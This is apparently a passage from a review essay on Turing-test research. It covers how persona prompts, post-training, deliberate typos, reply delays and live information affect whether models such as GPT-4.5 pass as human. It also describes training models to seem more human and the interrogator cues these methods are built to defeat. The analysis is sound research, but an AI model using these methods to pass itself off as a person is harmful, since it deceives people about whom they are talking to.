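The formula for two-party tests gives a d′ of about −0.19 for this result, which implies that GPT-4o would win about 55% of its games in a three-party test. In the actual three-party study, students picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 69% of games and LLaMa in 45%, so GPT-4o would probably have scored between them. The prediction is rough, because that study used a different persona and the conversion assumes that a second witness doesn't change how interrogators judge. Even so, GPT-4o's 21% evidently reflects its prompt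 much more than its abilities.

The undergraduate result also allows a comparison between generations, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the same persona prompt. Interrogators could tell GPT-4 from people slightly (a d′ of 0.34) but couldn't tell GPT-4o from people. The participants were different, but undergraduates were harder to fool in the three-party study, so less skilled interrogators are unlikely to explain the difference. This is reasonable evidence that the newer model was more convincing, though it doesn't show whether the improvement came from size, capability or post-training.

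### GPT-4.5, LLaMa and GPT-5

The best-controlled comparison between two large models is between GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with the persona prompt. Both played in the same experiment, with the same instructions, against the same pool of people. GPT-4.5 led by 17 points, which is far too large a gap to attribute to chance. The cause is again unclear, because OpenAI and Meta used different data and post-training, and only LLaMa's size is public. GPT-4.5 does not have a general advantage, since the two models were level with the minimal prompt.

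GPT-5's 59% in the 15-minute games was lower than GPT-4.5's score, but the test conditions also differed. GPT-5 faced new interrogators, who had three times as long to question it, and it used a prompt that Jones and Bergen had chosen for its performance with other models.

LLaMa took part in both experiments, so GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can be compared by their leads over it. GPT-4.5 led by 11 points among Prolific workers in the five-minute games, and GPT-5 led by 4 points in the longer games. GPT-5's lead was about 7 points smaller (95% interval −8 to 22), so it may be a little less convincing than GPT-4.5, equally convincing or more convincing.

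This check was possible only because LLaMa's parameters are public, so anyone can run the identical model years later. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, so nobody can do the same with that model. Jones and Bergen accessed GPT-5 through gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that points to whichever version OpenAI currently offers, so later researchers may not get the same model. After what happened with GPT-3.5, it would be wise for experimenters to include at least one open model and record the exact versions of the others.

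### How post-training can give a model away

GPT-4.5 has the same parameters and knowledge whichever prompt it receives, yet it won twice as often with a persona. Its lower win rate without one must have been due to its default behaviour rather than its size or ability. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

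That default behaviour comes largely from post-training. Interrogators in the public game often caught AI witnesses because their replies were generic or unnatural. Jones and Bergen suggested that this happens because models learn to produce likely text and developers then train them to avoid controversial opinions. The resulting replies are typical of people in general but lack the quirks of any particular person. Jones and Bergen proposed testing models that had not gone through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards highly rated answers.

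*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) includes a similar test, in which a classifier judged social media replies. The models without instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, were almost always the hardest to detect. The classifier was right about them 75% to 85% of the time. They included the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Even the smaller one was harder to detect than most tuned models, so post-training seems to have mattered more than size here.

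It is less certain that people would notice the same difference. A classifier can pick up statistical patterns that human judges miss, as Zhao and colleagues found with answers about short stories. Models without instruction tuning are also hard to use as witnesses in a live test, because they tend to continue a text rather than follow the rules of a game.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed human judges a Reddit post followed by two discussions of it, side by side. Reddit users had written one, and either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had written the other, with the same number of comments and about the same number of words. The prompt asked the model to behave like Reddit users but gave it no personas. After removing participants who failed attention checks, the team had 1,205 judgements from 203 people.

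Participants identified the human discussion 66% of the time when the other discussion was by GPT-4o and 56% of the time when it was by Llama (p < 0.001). The much larger LLaMa in the three-party study had also beaten GPT-4o when both had minimal prompts, so the order was the same in two quite different experiments. But a reader can't ask questions, which makes it easier to misjudge a discussion than a witness.

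Bouleimen and colleagues predicted the result before collecting data. They think Meta probably trained Llama on social media conversations, and that OpenAI refined GPT-4o for reliability and safety as a commercial chatbot. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Both models had post-training, so if post-training is the cause, the difference must come from the kind each received.

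The comments from the most accurate participants do suggest that the models sounded like assistants. Over 80% of them mentioned style, such as a lack of sarcasm or excessive politeness. Several complained that the models wrote too much, although the discussions were about equally long. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models said less in the same number of words because they used so many of them to explain things.

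One older result suggests that models have not steadily become harder to identify. Bouleimen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants identified forum discussions written by GPT-3 59% of the time, about the same as the 61% average for GPT-4o and Llama 3. However, paid crowdworkers wrote the human discussions in that experiment, and they may have been less convincing than real Reddit users.

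### Training a model to seem human

If post-training can make a model sound like an assistant, it should also be able to make one sound like a person. Hasan and colleagues tried this. They began with the public transcripts of the three-party games and kept 557 in which both conversations had at least 50 words. GPT-5 read each pair, guessed which witness was human and gave its reasons. They distilled 2,735 such reasons into 32 statements about human conversation, and later kept the 16 most useful for telling people from machines.

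To score a new dialogue, GPT-5 rates how well each statement fits, from 1 to 5. The ratings are then combined in a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b.

Here each a is the rating of a statement, each w is that statement's weight, and b is a constant. Hasan and colleagues obtained the weights by fitting a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the witnesses' real identities. The regression identified witnesses correctly about 77% of the time.

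Brief, casual replies have by far the largest weight, 1.37. Raising GPT-5's rating on that statement from 1 to 5 adds about 5.5 to the score. Typos and lowercase writing also count in favour of being human. Natural use of slang has a small negative weight, perhaps because so many of the machines in these transcripts were prompted to use slang. The score therefore partly describes how people differ from those machines, rather than how people talk in general.

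To check the score on different material, Hasan and colleagues applied it to conversations from a study of communication about cancer. Conversations with human patients averaged −1.66, and those with GPT-3.5 playing the patient averaged −4.68.

Hasan and colleagues then used the score to train models. Eight models wrote 12,600 dialogues in which an invented patient talks to a doctor. GPT-5 scored every dialogue, and the researchers formed 7,175 pairs in which one dialogue was clearly more human than the other. They trained seven open models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's parameters to make the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely.

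The seven models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and all of them improved on the score. Larger models did not improve more at sounding human. The biggest gains went to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and to the smallest Llama, both of which had started from relatively high scores. Results on a test of emotional intelligence before training rose with size, from 23 for the smallest model to 63 for the largest. The models came from different families and generations, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

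The dialogues used for training also allow a comparison by size, because they include two OpenAI model families in three sizes each. OpenAI doesn't publish the parameter counts, but the names show the order of size within each family. Higher scores mean more humanlike.

| Family | Full model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −5.38 | −4.64 | −4.00 |
| GPT-5 | −3.72 | −5.16 | −3.97 |

In the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model seemed the most human and the largest the least. In the GPT-5 family, the full model was slightly ahead of the smallest, and the middle one was far behind. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, at −3.59, scored higher than all six GPT models. Size had no obvious consistent effect on these scores, but the judge was GPT-5 rather than a person, and the sizes within a family may have had different training.

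People judged only one of the trained models. Hasan and colleagues recruited 69 people on Prolific to play a doctor and talk to two chatbots side by side, both playing the same patient. The participants said which seemed more human. The trained Qwen model scored 62% over its comparisons, the original Qwen 54%, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, 34%.

Every opponent was another chatbot, so these are not pass rates. The trained model was more convincing than the others, but it might still have lost most of its games against a real person. Its lead over the original Qwen is also modest for just over 200 comparisons per model, and some of it could be luck. The result does support a point that Jones and Bergen make in defence of prompting, that developers could build a human manner into a model and do without a persona prompt. The model's default style would then no longer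 give it away to an interrogator.

### How old the tested models are

Turing tests take time to run and publish, so the models they use are often out of date when the results appear. GPT-4.5 had already been withdrawn when the three-party study came out in May 2026. Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, but they used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 and, in their other comparison, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

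The most recent model to have played the witness seems to be ChatGPT 5.2, in the Finnish test by Segersven and Henttonen. In 36 games, the judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model therefore won 48% of the decided games, with a 95% interval from about 32% to 65%. That interval is too wide to tell whether ChatGPT 5.2 did better or worse than GPT-5, and the two tests also differed.

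Models released in 2026 have appeared in this research mainly as judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on judging finished conversations. No published experiment appears to have used either model, or anything newer, as a witness with human interrogators. The evidence on witnesses therefore lags behind the newest models by at least most of a year, and by more than a year for the larger experiments. Newer models may be better at keeping up a persona, but their post-training has also changed, so the older results don't show whether they would pass more often.

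## Varying the prompt: persona, style and errors

An experimenter can change a model's default manner in minutes by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing it through post-training takes data and computing power. In the San Diego experiments, changing the prompt often affected the pass rate more than changing the model did.

### What a prompt can set

The prompts in the 2023 public game shared most of their text. Each contained the rules, a description of the chat interface, some recent news, and a name and home city for the witness. Jones and Bergen varied the opening, which described the witness's personality and way of writing, including how much it misspelled. Some openings described the model as a human, others as an AI pretending to be one.

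The common text already contained instructions to make the model write more like a human. The model had to keep its messages very short, mostly under 30 characters, and avoid anything awkward to type on an ordinary keyboard or anything that suggested it was an AI.

The opening of Dragon, the most successful prompt, describes someone young and casual who heard about the game on TikTok and may flatter the interrogator or make fun of them. This person types mostly in lowercase, misspells words out of haste, and never writes a full sentence when a word or two is enough. They are bad at maths and readily admit what they don't know. Several instructions also limit this style. The prompt bans some dated slang and tells the model to use slang and misspellings sparingly at the start, because it is talking to a stranger.

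The 2025 preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* gives the full text of the persona prompt used in the three-party study, which is calmer. The prompt describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to seem human. Replies are usually under five words, without apostrophes or a final full stop. The character uses some slang, has a dry sense of humour, and sometimes asks a question back. They don't know much about the world and don't pretend to. Unlike Dragon, this prompt doesn't ask for spelling mistakes.

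The minimal prompt replaces all of this with two sentences telling the model that it is in a Turing test and that its goal is to convince the interrogator that it is human. It keeps the rules, the news and the request for short messages, so only the instructions on character and style are minimal.

### From 6% to 50% with the same model

GPT-4 passed in 6% of its games with a prompt codenamed India and in 50% with one codenamed Dragon. It played only 18 games with India and passed once, so its true pass rate with that prompt could be as high as a quarter. Even then, the gap is far too large to be chance. Other prompts fell in between, such as Sierra, with which GPT-4 passed in 39% of 90 games. With several prompts, it did no better than ELIZA, which passed in 22% of its games.

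One of the prompts came from AI21 Labs, which had used it in Human or Not. With this prompt, the AI passed in 21% of 43 games in San Diego, compared with about 40% for the bots in the original game. A prompt's pass rate evidently doesn't carry over from one experiment to another, though the 40% covers many bots in a quite different game.

The public game's overall pass rates slightly overstate Dragon's advantage, because interrogators improved with practice and 83% of Dragon's games were against people playing for the first time. For the other GPT-4 prompts with published figures, that share was about half at most. In first games alone, pass rates range from 11% for India to 51% for Dragon, and the rate for a prompt called November is 43%, up from 31% overall. Prompts still made a large difference, but some of the weaker ones were better than their overall rates suggest.

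### Spelling mistakes and temperature

Most of the prompts differed in many ways, so you can't tell from their pass rates which instructions helped. Jones and Bergen also ran two small experiments in which they changed one thing at a time. One varied how many spelling and grammar mistakes the prompt asked for. The table shows the pass rates, with the number of games in brackets.

| Base prompt | No errors | Few errors | Some errors | Many errors |
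|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sardonic, revised version | 20% (90) | 24% (90) | – | – |
| TikTok, first version | – | – | 12% (16) | 39% (90) |
| TikTok, revised version | – | 35% (57) | 50% (855) | – |

In all three comparisons, the prompt that asked for more errors did better. The four-point difference for the sardonic prompt could easily be chance. The other two differences are borderline individually (p is about 0.05 and 0.03), and a combined test of all three gives a p-value of about 0.01. That value is probably too low, because witnesses that did badly got fewer games, and the 12% pass rate comes from two passes in 16 games. Errors probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much. The experiment changed only the request for errors, and GPT-4 may not have made them in proportion to what was asked.

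Mistakes could help an AI pass for human because people expect a machine to spell correctly, so a typo looks like evidence of a person. Programmers had this idea long before language models. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes Julia, a 1990s chatbot that simulated human typing by pausing and leaving in some errors.

But most earlier research on chatbots found that typing errors made them seem less human, according to the review in *Beyond Words* (2025), a paper on giving chatbots human typing habits. The setting may explain the different results. Someone who wants help from a service chatbot may take a typo as a sign of a poor product, while an interrogator in a Turing test is looking for anything a machine wouldn't do. Mistakes can backfire there too, and some interrogators in the public game identified the AI because its errors were unconvincing or too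 frequent.

The other experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is. One sardonic prompt passed in 29% of 35 games at a temperature of 0.2, 35% of 92 games at 0.5, and 31% of 446 games at 1. A revised version passed in 23% of 146 games at 0.7 and 24% of 90 games at 1. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The revised TikTok prompt is the exception, passing in 30% of 80 games at a temperature of 0.7 and in 50% of 855 games at a temperature of 1, the setting Dragon used. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, though Dragon's many first-time interrogators may explain some of it. Jones and Bergen's conclusion that temperature had no consistent effect is a fair summary of the three prompts, but temperature may still matter for some of them.

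### Why edits don't add up

Dragon is a light revision of Sierra, the best prompt until then. Jones and Bergen made it less informal, partly by asking for some errors instead of many.

The effect of an edit seems to depend on what else the prompt contains. Going from many errors to some cut the pass rate of the first TikTok version from 39% to 12%. The revision that turned Sierra into Dragon made the same change in errors, along with other rewording, but Dragon's pass rate was 11 points higher than Sierra's. If the effects of edits simply added up, the other rewording must have raised the rate by about 38 points, yet similar edits to other prompts didn't have this effect.

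One plausible reason is that an interrogator reacts to the whole character. Frequent misspellings might suit an otherwise restrained witness but look forced in one who already uses too much slang. The effect of an instruction would then depend on the others in the prompt, and an experimenter could only discover it by testing them together.

The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The low rate for the first TikTok version with some errors is based on only 16 games. Dragon's lead over Sierra is borderline significant (p is about 0.05). It is even less certain in first games alone, where Dragon had 51% and Sierra 38%, because Sierra played only 37 of them. Dragon's own rate is solid, since the 2024 trial confirmed it on new people. Jones and Bergen base their belief that small edits have unexpected effects partly on their experience of writing dozens of prompts, which is some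 evidence but not a controlled result.

### The persona against the minimal prompt

The three-party study provides much better evidence because the software assigned the prompts at random within the same experiment. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa-3.1-405B's from 38% to 56%. The table shows the results for each group of participants, with the number of games in brackets.

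| Model | Participants | Minimal prompt | Persona prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Students | 28% (65) | 69% (107) | 41 |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific workers | 42% (76) | 76% (147) | 33 |
| LLaMa | Students | 26% (53) | 45% (108) | 19 |
| LLaMa | Prolific workers | 47% (70) | 65% (139) | 18 |

The persona helped both models in both groups, and Jones and Bergen found the overall effect significant in each (p < 0.001). It lowered GPT-4.5's d′ from about 0.53 to −0.87. That shift of 1.4 is larger than the gap of 1.04 between ELIZA and real people in the same study.

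Each interrogator was due to meet the persona twice, once with each model, and so might recognise it. Jones and Bergen anticipated this and checked whether interrogators did better the second time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports no reliable improvement among either the students (p = 0.11) or the Prolific workers (p = 0.91).

The same persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 about twice as much as LLaMa, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). So we can't assume that a persona would help every model equally. GPT-4.5 may have followed the instructions more closely, or it may have sounded less human without them, though its win rate with the minimal prompt was close to LLaMa's.

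The experiment also can't show which part of the persona made the difference, because it added the character, punctuation, slang, limited knowledge and lack of effort all at once. Length may matter less than it seems, because the persona asked for replies of under five words and the text common to both prompts already asked for messages under 30 characters, which is about the same. But the models may have followed one instruction more closely than the other, and Hasan and colleagues found that brief, casual replies were the strongest sign of a human in these conversations.

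Evidence from the Turing Hotel, the group-chat experiment with symmetric roles, also suggests that message length alone doesn't determine whether an AI passes for human. Di Maio and colleagues found that people's accuracy stayed fairly stable across model families, even though average message length varied widely between them.

*The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) offers an explanation of how so little text can change a model's behaviour so much. The persona opening has 187 words and the minimal one has 21. A Transformer, the kind of network behind these models, uses the parameters fixed in training to compute temporary parameters from the prompt. It then uses these to transform its representation of the text, much as it uses the fixed ones. The number of temporary parameters grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

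This describes how a prompt can affect a model but doesn't explain why this prompt succeeded. A 166-word prompt about gardening would have created just as many temporary parameters, but presumably wouldn't have helped GPT-4.5 win many more games.

### Changing one trait of a character

*AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Monterrey, came closer to isolating a single trait. The team translated Sierra into Spanish and gave GPT-4o the character of a well-off young person from Monterrey, with Mexican slang, local news and current taste in music. They then made three versions meant to differ in agreeableness, the tendency to be kind, trusting and cooperative. Each version's prompt included a score from 1 to 5 for each of nine statements from a standard personality questionnaire, such as "Is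 generally trusting".

Each of 102 students talked to all three versions for five minutes. A researcher in another room pasted or typed each question into ChatGPT and retyped the answer into the chat, so the replies came at the speed of a human typist. The researchers repeated the instructions before every reply because, in early trials, ChatGPT had followed them less closely as the conversation went on.

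The students judged each of the three versions human more than half the time, and the agreeable one more than 60% of the time. Each version received about a hundred verdicts, so each rate has a margin of error of around ten points. The students had been told that their partners might be human or artificial, but none were human. Students who expected a mixture would have called some of the machines human whatever the machines wrote, so the rates don't measure how well the students could tell GPT-4o from a person.

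The agreeable version was also not consistently agreeable. It scored 4 for kindness and cooperation, but it also scored 4 for finding fault with others and being cold, compared with 3 for the neutral version. In the pilot study, participants had rated an even more agreeable version slightly lower. The result is at best weak evidence that a friendly witness does well.

Friendliness may give a model away only when it sounds like customer service, and a friendly student who uses local slang is quite different from a polite assistant. That could explain why this result seems to conflict with San Diego, where a sassy character did best and interrogators sometimes took excessive politeness as the sign of an AI.

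### What interrogators say about their verdicts

Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts help explain why a persona works so well. Jones and Bergen classified 709 reasons from the public game. About 35% concerned linguistic style, such as spelling, tone and length, and 27% social and emotional qualities, such as humour or a lack of personality. In the 2024 trial, the figures were 43% and 24%, and only 10% of reasons concerned knowledge and reasoning. In the three-party study, style was again the most common reason at 27%, followed by conversational flow at 23%.

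Many participants couldn't explain their choice. One compared GPT-4.5, with the persona prompt, to a real person and decided that the machine "had human vibes" while the person "had human imitation vibes".

A persona prompt mostly addresses the things interrogators notice. This is partly by design, since Jones and Bergen developed the Dragon prompt by reading transcripts and verdicts from the public game and revising their prompts in response. Interrogators complained that AI witnesses were verbose, generic and eager to help, while Dragon's character is terse, opinionated and not there to help.

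The restraint in the prompts also makes sense because no style will convince everyone, so an experimenter can only aim for one that puts off as few people as possible. Interrogators in the public game caught some witnesses for being too formal and others for being too informal, and they objected both to perfect grammar and to mistakes that looked fake. In the 2024 trial, the most common reasons for calling a witness an AI were a forced persona, too much informality and a lack of personality. Interrogators gave the same main reasons when they mistook real people for machines.

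Informal style also seems to have misled interrogators in the public game. Those who mistook an AI for a human often mentioned its informal tone, which the prompt had requested. Interrogators who correctly recognised a human rarely mentioned slang or informality, and often said instead that the person had a plausible backstory, which none of the style instructions would have supplied.

We should be careful about treating these reasons as causes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on copying the personalities of particular people, points out that self-reports suggest style plays a leading role but don't prove it. People often decide first and find a reason afterwards. GPT-4 had a persona in every game of the 2024 trial, so the paper is wrong to call the persona the decisive variable there. The three-party study did vary the persona at random, so it shows that the persona as a whole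 matters, and the reasons hint at which parts of it do.

### Ignorance as a sign of a human

Interrogators cited knowledge less often as a reason, but in the three-party study a lack of it was one of the best signs that a witness was human. One interrogator explained that a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". The other especially accurate reasons were about how a witness handled questions, such as whether it kept asking questions back.

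This reverses what Turing seems to have expected. In 1950, the difficulty would have been giving a machine enough knowledge of sonnets and chess. A language model can discuss both, and has to hold back to pass for human. The Dragon and three-party persona prompts both described the model as not knowing much. The minimal prompt included no such description, so a model that answered every question well was behaving as post-training had taught it to.

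The accuracy of this cue is an average over six machines. It may have worked well against models with the minimal prompt and poorly against GPT-4.5 with the persona, which could claim not to know things. Its accuracy also depends on the interrogator and their questions, since a witness can only show ignorance if a question calls for knowledge. Interrogators who noticed gaps in knowledge may also have been better at telling humans from machines in general.

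### Is a persona a cheap trick?

If interrogators pay so much attention to style, a machine might pass by leaving out full stops. Such tricks have a long history in the Turing test, though it is hard to see them as progress in artificial intelligence. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* describes a program that Philip Maymin entered for the Loebner Prize in 1995, which typed so slowly that one judge had time for only one or two questions.

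The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* similarly says that GPT-4.5 passed the three-party test "by pretending to be dumber", after researchers told it to make typos and be bad at maths. However, the prompt it quotes is Dragon, from the 2023 game. GPT-4.5's persona prompt did not ask for typos or mention maths. The general point is still partly right, because that prompt did tell the model to skip punctuation and admit to limited knowledge.

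Jones and Bergen accept that style explains some of the result but deny that it can explain all of it. In a three-party test, the machine competes directly with a person, so to win most of its games it has to seem more human than most of the people it faces, not just plausible. They conclude that a model can fail for superficial reasons but needs more than superficial tricks to succeed.

Other results support the claim that a persona isn't enough. LLaMa had the same persona as GPT-4.5, but its win rate was 17 percentage points lower. The one-billion-parameter Llama that Rahimov and colleagues tested won only 29% of its paired chats with a persona prompt, though that prompt was different. Any of these models could presumably leave out full stops, but staying in character while answering unexpected questions takes more ability. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*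 (Dolan, 2026) quotes Jones as saying that a well-prompted model can show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" as people.

But the argument from direct competition is weaker than it sounds. If interrogators judge who is human mainly by style, a witness with the right style can beat real people who write differently. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experiment could test this by giving the persona prompt to half of the human witnesses. If GPT-4.5's lead disappeared, style would look like a much more likely explanation for it.

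GPT-4.5 usually lost without the persona, so to pass for human it probably needed both the ability to hold a conversation and the right manner, which the persona supplied.

### Who deserves the credit

A related objection is that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. People devised the 19-year-old persona and decided how it should type. In the preprint, Jones and Bergen thank a colleague, Sydney Taylor, for helping to write the persona, which they chose over other prompts in a trial run.

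In the preprint, they called the question of credit "a distinction without a difference". They argued that ELIZA's successes also depend on its programmer, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They added that a model is capable partly because a prompt can easily change its behaviour. In the published version, they also pointed out that every AI system needs some instruction. A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting to being an AI.

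These replies are convincing if the question is whether such systems can deceive people. Someone messaged by a fraudulent bot is no safer because a human wrote its prompt. The successful prompts are public, so the fraudster wouldn't need to write one.

They are less convincing if the question is what the model can do by itself. Few people would credit ELIZA rather than Weizenbaum with the idea of imitating a therapist, so making the comparison with ELIZA almost amounts to conceding the point. Training wouldn't settle the matter either. When Hasan and colleagues trained models to sound more human, they used transcripts of real people's games to work out what to reward, so the knowledge of what seems human still came from outside the model.

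The published paper is more cautious than the preprint here. Jones and Bergen still say that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, but they now call it significant that models fail with the minimal prompt. That prompt told GPT-4.5 what the test was and what it had to achieve, but GPT-4.5 didn't infer that it should write like a bored teenager. This is the basis for Bergen's remark, which Dolan also reports, that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how.

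The evidence for the second half of that remark is still limited to a few models and one minimal prompt. Asking the models to think first about how people behave in such games might have produced better results. People weren't good at predicting what would work either. The same researchers wrote both Dragon and India, and they could learn the difference from thousands of games, while GPT-4.5 had a two-sentence prompt and no feedback from earlier games. A fairer comparison would give a model the same transcripts and verdicts, ask it to write its own persona, and test that persona against one written by people.

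## Varying live information and other tools

A persona prompt tells a model how to write and who to be, but the interrogator can still ask what day it is. A language model learns nothing after its training ends, so it can answer only if the software around it supplies the date. Access to current facts might explain some of the variation in pass rates. Nobody seems to have measured how much, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

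### Five levels of access

An experimenter can give a witness anything from no current facts to a private archive. Each of the five levels below lets the model answer a different kind of question.

| Level | What the model receives | A question it can then answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The rules of the game and a persona | "Who wrote Hamlet?" |
| News in the prompt | A list of recent events, fixed before the game | "Who won the Super Bowl?" |
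| Clock and location | The local time and a home city | "What time is it where you are?" |
| Search during the chat | Web pages that the software fetches on request | "Is it raining there?" |
| Personal records | One person's messages, biography and habits | "Where did we go last summer?" |

News, the time and a location are just extra text in the prompt, though the software has to update the time at every turn. Search is more complicated because the model must recognise that a search is needed, write a query and read the results before it replies. Personal records are often too long for the prompt, so the software usually adds only the passages that most resemble the current conversation, a technique called retrieval.

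### What every San Diego witness knew

In all three San Diego studies, every witness built on a language model had the news, the time and a location. Jones and Bergen updated the news periodically during the 2023 public game. Their published news list starts with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, includes the release of GPT-4, and ends with the three most popular songs in the United States.

The software drew the home city from the places where visitors to the website lived. It favoured cities where a player was likely to be awake, so a witness was unlikely to claim to be chatting from a city where it was four in the morning. Before each message, the software also added the game's start time, the current time in that city, and the time remaining.

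None of these witnesses could search the web. The prompt told the model that the interrogator would have internet access and would expect the witness to have it too. If the interrogator asked about something like the weather, the model was to make an educated guess.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had live information in the 2024 trial, as did the models with the minimal prompt in the three-party study. GPT-4.5's rise from 36% to 73% therefore shows the effect of adding a persona to a model that already had live information. The gain might be larger or smaller for a model without it.

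ELIZA had no news or clock, but it differs from a language model in so many other ways that comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of live information. The early 2023 software, which had no home city and a clock set to UTC, can't be used to isolate it either, because Jones and Bergen also changed the reply delay and released new prompts during the experiment.

No published Turing test appears to have run a randomised ablation, in which some interrogators question a model given the news and others question the same model, with the same persona, without it. The San Diego results are compatible with the news, clock and city having raised the pass rate by twenty points or having made no difference.

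### What questions about current facts revealed

In the 2023 game, asking about the time or current events was one of the more effective ways to catch an AI. Jones and Bergen suggested this was because the model had no real-time connection to the world. They proposed that future experiments give models web browsing and chain-of-thought reasoning, which lets a model write notes before it replies.

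These witnesses already had a clock and a list of news in the prompt, but that evidently wasn't always enough. An interrogator could ask about something too recent or too minor for the list, such as last night's match. The model could also misuse the information it had. In Jones and Bergen's study, the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts included witnesses not knowing the local time and making mistakes when converting between time zones.

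Interrogators who asked about current events in the 2024 trial also tended to give more accurate verdicts, but Jones and Bergen warn that this evidence is purely correlational. People who think to ask about the news may be better at spotting machines anyway.

Asking about the weather, by contrast, was one of the least effective strategies in both the 2023 game and the three-party study, even though the model had no weather data. This may be because the interrogator rarely knows the right answer. "Sunny" is a safe guess for San Diego, and few people would look up the forecast during a five-minute game. A wrong time is much easier to notice. If this explanation is right, a witness needs live information mainly for facts that the interrogator already knows or can check at a glance.

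The 2024 trial and the five-minute three-party games didn't include web search or a scratchpad, so it is still unknown whether either tool helps a model pass for human. A scratchpad might help a model decide whether its character would know an answer, which is a different problem from finding the answer.

### How information can give a witness away

Interrogators often take ignorance as a sign of a human, so a better-informed witness may be less convincing. Some of the most effective interrogators in the 2023 game discussed a specialised subject or wrote in a language other than English. They reasoned that a random stranger was unlikely to share their unusual background, so a witness who could keep up was probably a machine. The prompt's list of languages therefore restricted the model, which had to act as if it couldn't understand any others.

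Web search would make this harder. A model with search could answer almost any factual question, while the real person in a three-party test might say "no idea". The model would have to work out what its character would know and bother to look up.

Even a list of news creates this problem. The news in the three-party study's prompt included the German federal election, but the persona was a 19-year-old who didn't know much about the world, so a witness who accurately recited the result would have been out of character.

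Knowledge is less suspicious when the interrogator can see how a person might have found it. One interrogator in the 2024 trial was completely certain that a witness was human because it had taken a while to "Google" Addis Ababa. The witness was GPT-4, which had no access to Google, and a formula set the delay before its reply.

Information can also appear in the wrong form. Jones and Bergen's categories for interrogators' reasons include writing times with a time zone, which is normal in a computer's timestamp but odd in a casual chat. Another category is a dialect that doesn't match the witness's location. A witness with no home city would have avoided this mismatch, but it would also have had no answer when asked where it lived, one of the most ordinary questions in small talk.

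### Reply timing

The San Diego software delays each reply to hide the model's speed. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* gives the full formula for the three-party study, which is the same as in the 2024 trial:

delay in seconds = 1 + a × (characters in the reply) + b × (characters in the previous message) + g.

The first term is a minimum delay. The second represents typing, where *a* varies randomly around 0.3 seconds per character. The third represents reading, where *b* varies around 0.03. The last term, *g*, represents thinking. The software draws it from a gamma distribution with parameters 2.5 and 0.25, which produces mostly short pauses and a few longer ones.

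Suppose the witness sends a 30-character reply to a 60-character message. Without the thinking time, the average delay is

1 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.03 × 60 = 1 + 9 + 1.8 = 11.8 seconds.

The average thinking time depends on whether the second gamma parameter, 0.25, is a scale or a rate. If it is a scale, the average is 2.5 × 0.25, or about 0.6 seconds, and the whole delay is about 12 seconds. If it is a rate, the average is 2.5 / 0.25, or 10 seconds, and the whole delay is about 22 seconds. It is more likely a scale, because Jones and Bergen built the site in Python, whose usual gamma functions take a scale.

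The 2023 paper gives a typing time of 0.3 seconds per character in its main text but 0.03 in its appendix. The appendix figure is probably a misprint, because 0.3 seconds per character is about 40 words a minute, a normal typing speed, while 0.03 would be about 400.

The delay is another reason to request short answers in the prompt. A message of the maximum 300 characters would take over 90 seconds to arrive, almost a third of the game.

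The formula ignores the difficulty of the question. Turing's example sum has a six-digit answer, which the software would send after about four seconds. Few people could do the sum that quickly, and the respondent in Turing's example takes about thirty seconds. A persona that is bad at maths avoids the problem by not giving the right answer.

Interrogators pay attention to timing but sometimes misread it. In the 2023 game, they cited slow replies as a sign of a human about equally often for people and machines, so Jones and Bergen concluded that the delay was well calibrated. In the 2024 trial, one interrogator was certain that a human witness was an AI, partly because the replies were slow.

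Experimenters can also remove timing as a clue. In the Finnish test, the software showed the judge both answers to a question at the same time. This is less like an ordinary chat, but it keeps a slow search or fast typing from affecting the verdict.

### Common ground and the Finnish test

Some of the best questions for identifying a person are about knowledge that a group shares and outsiders lack. This knowledge is harder to give a model than news, because people may never have written it down. Students in the three-party study could ask about the latest slang or the best place for lunch on campus. Jones and Bergen tried to prepare the models by adding the current psychology class schedule to the prompt. For conversations with Prolific workers, they added how much the task paid.

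The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* suggests that common ground among the students is a possible reason. But most of the time the students still judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human. The paper leaves open how much common ground helps people identify the AI.

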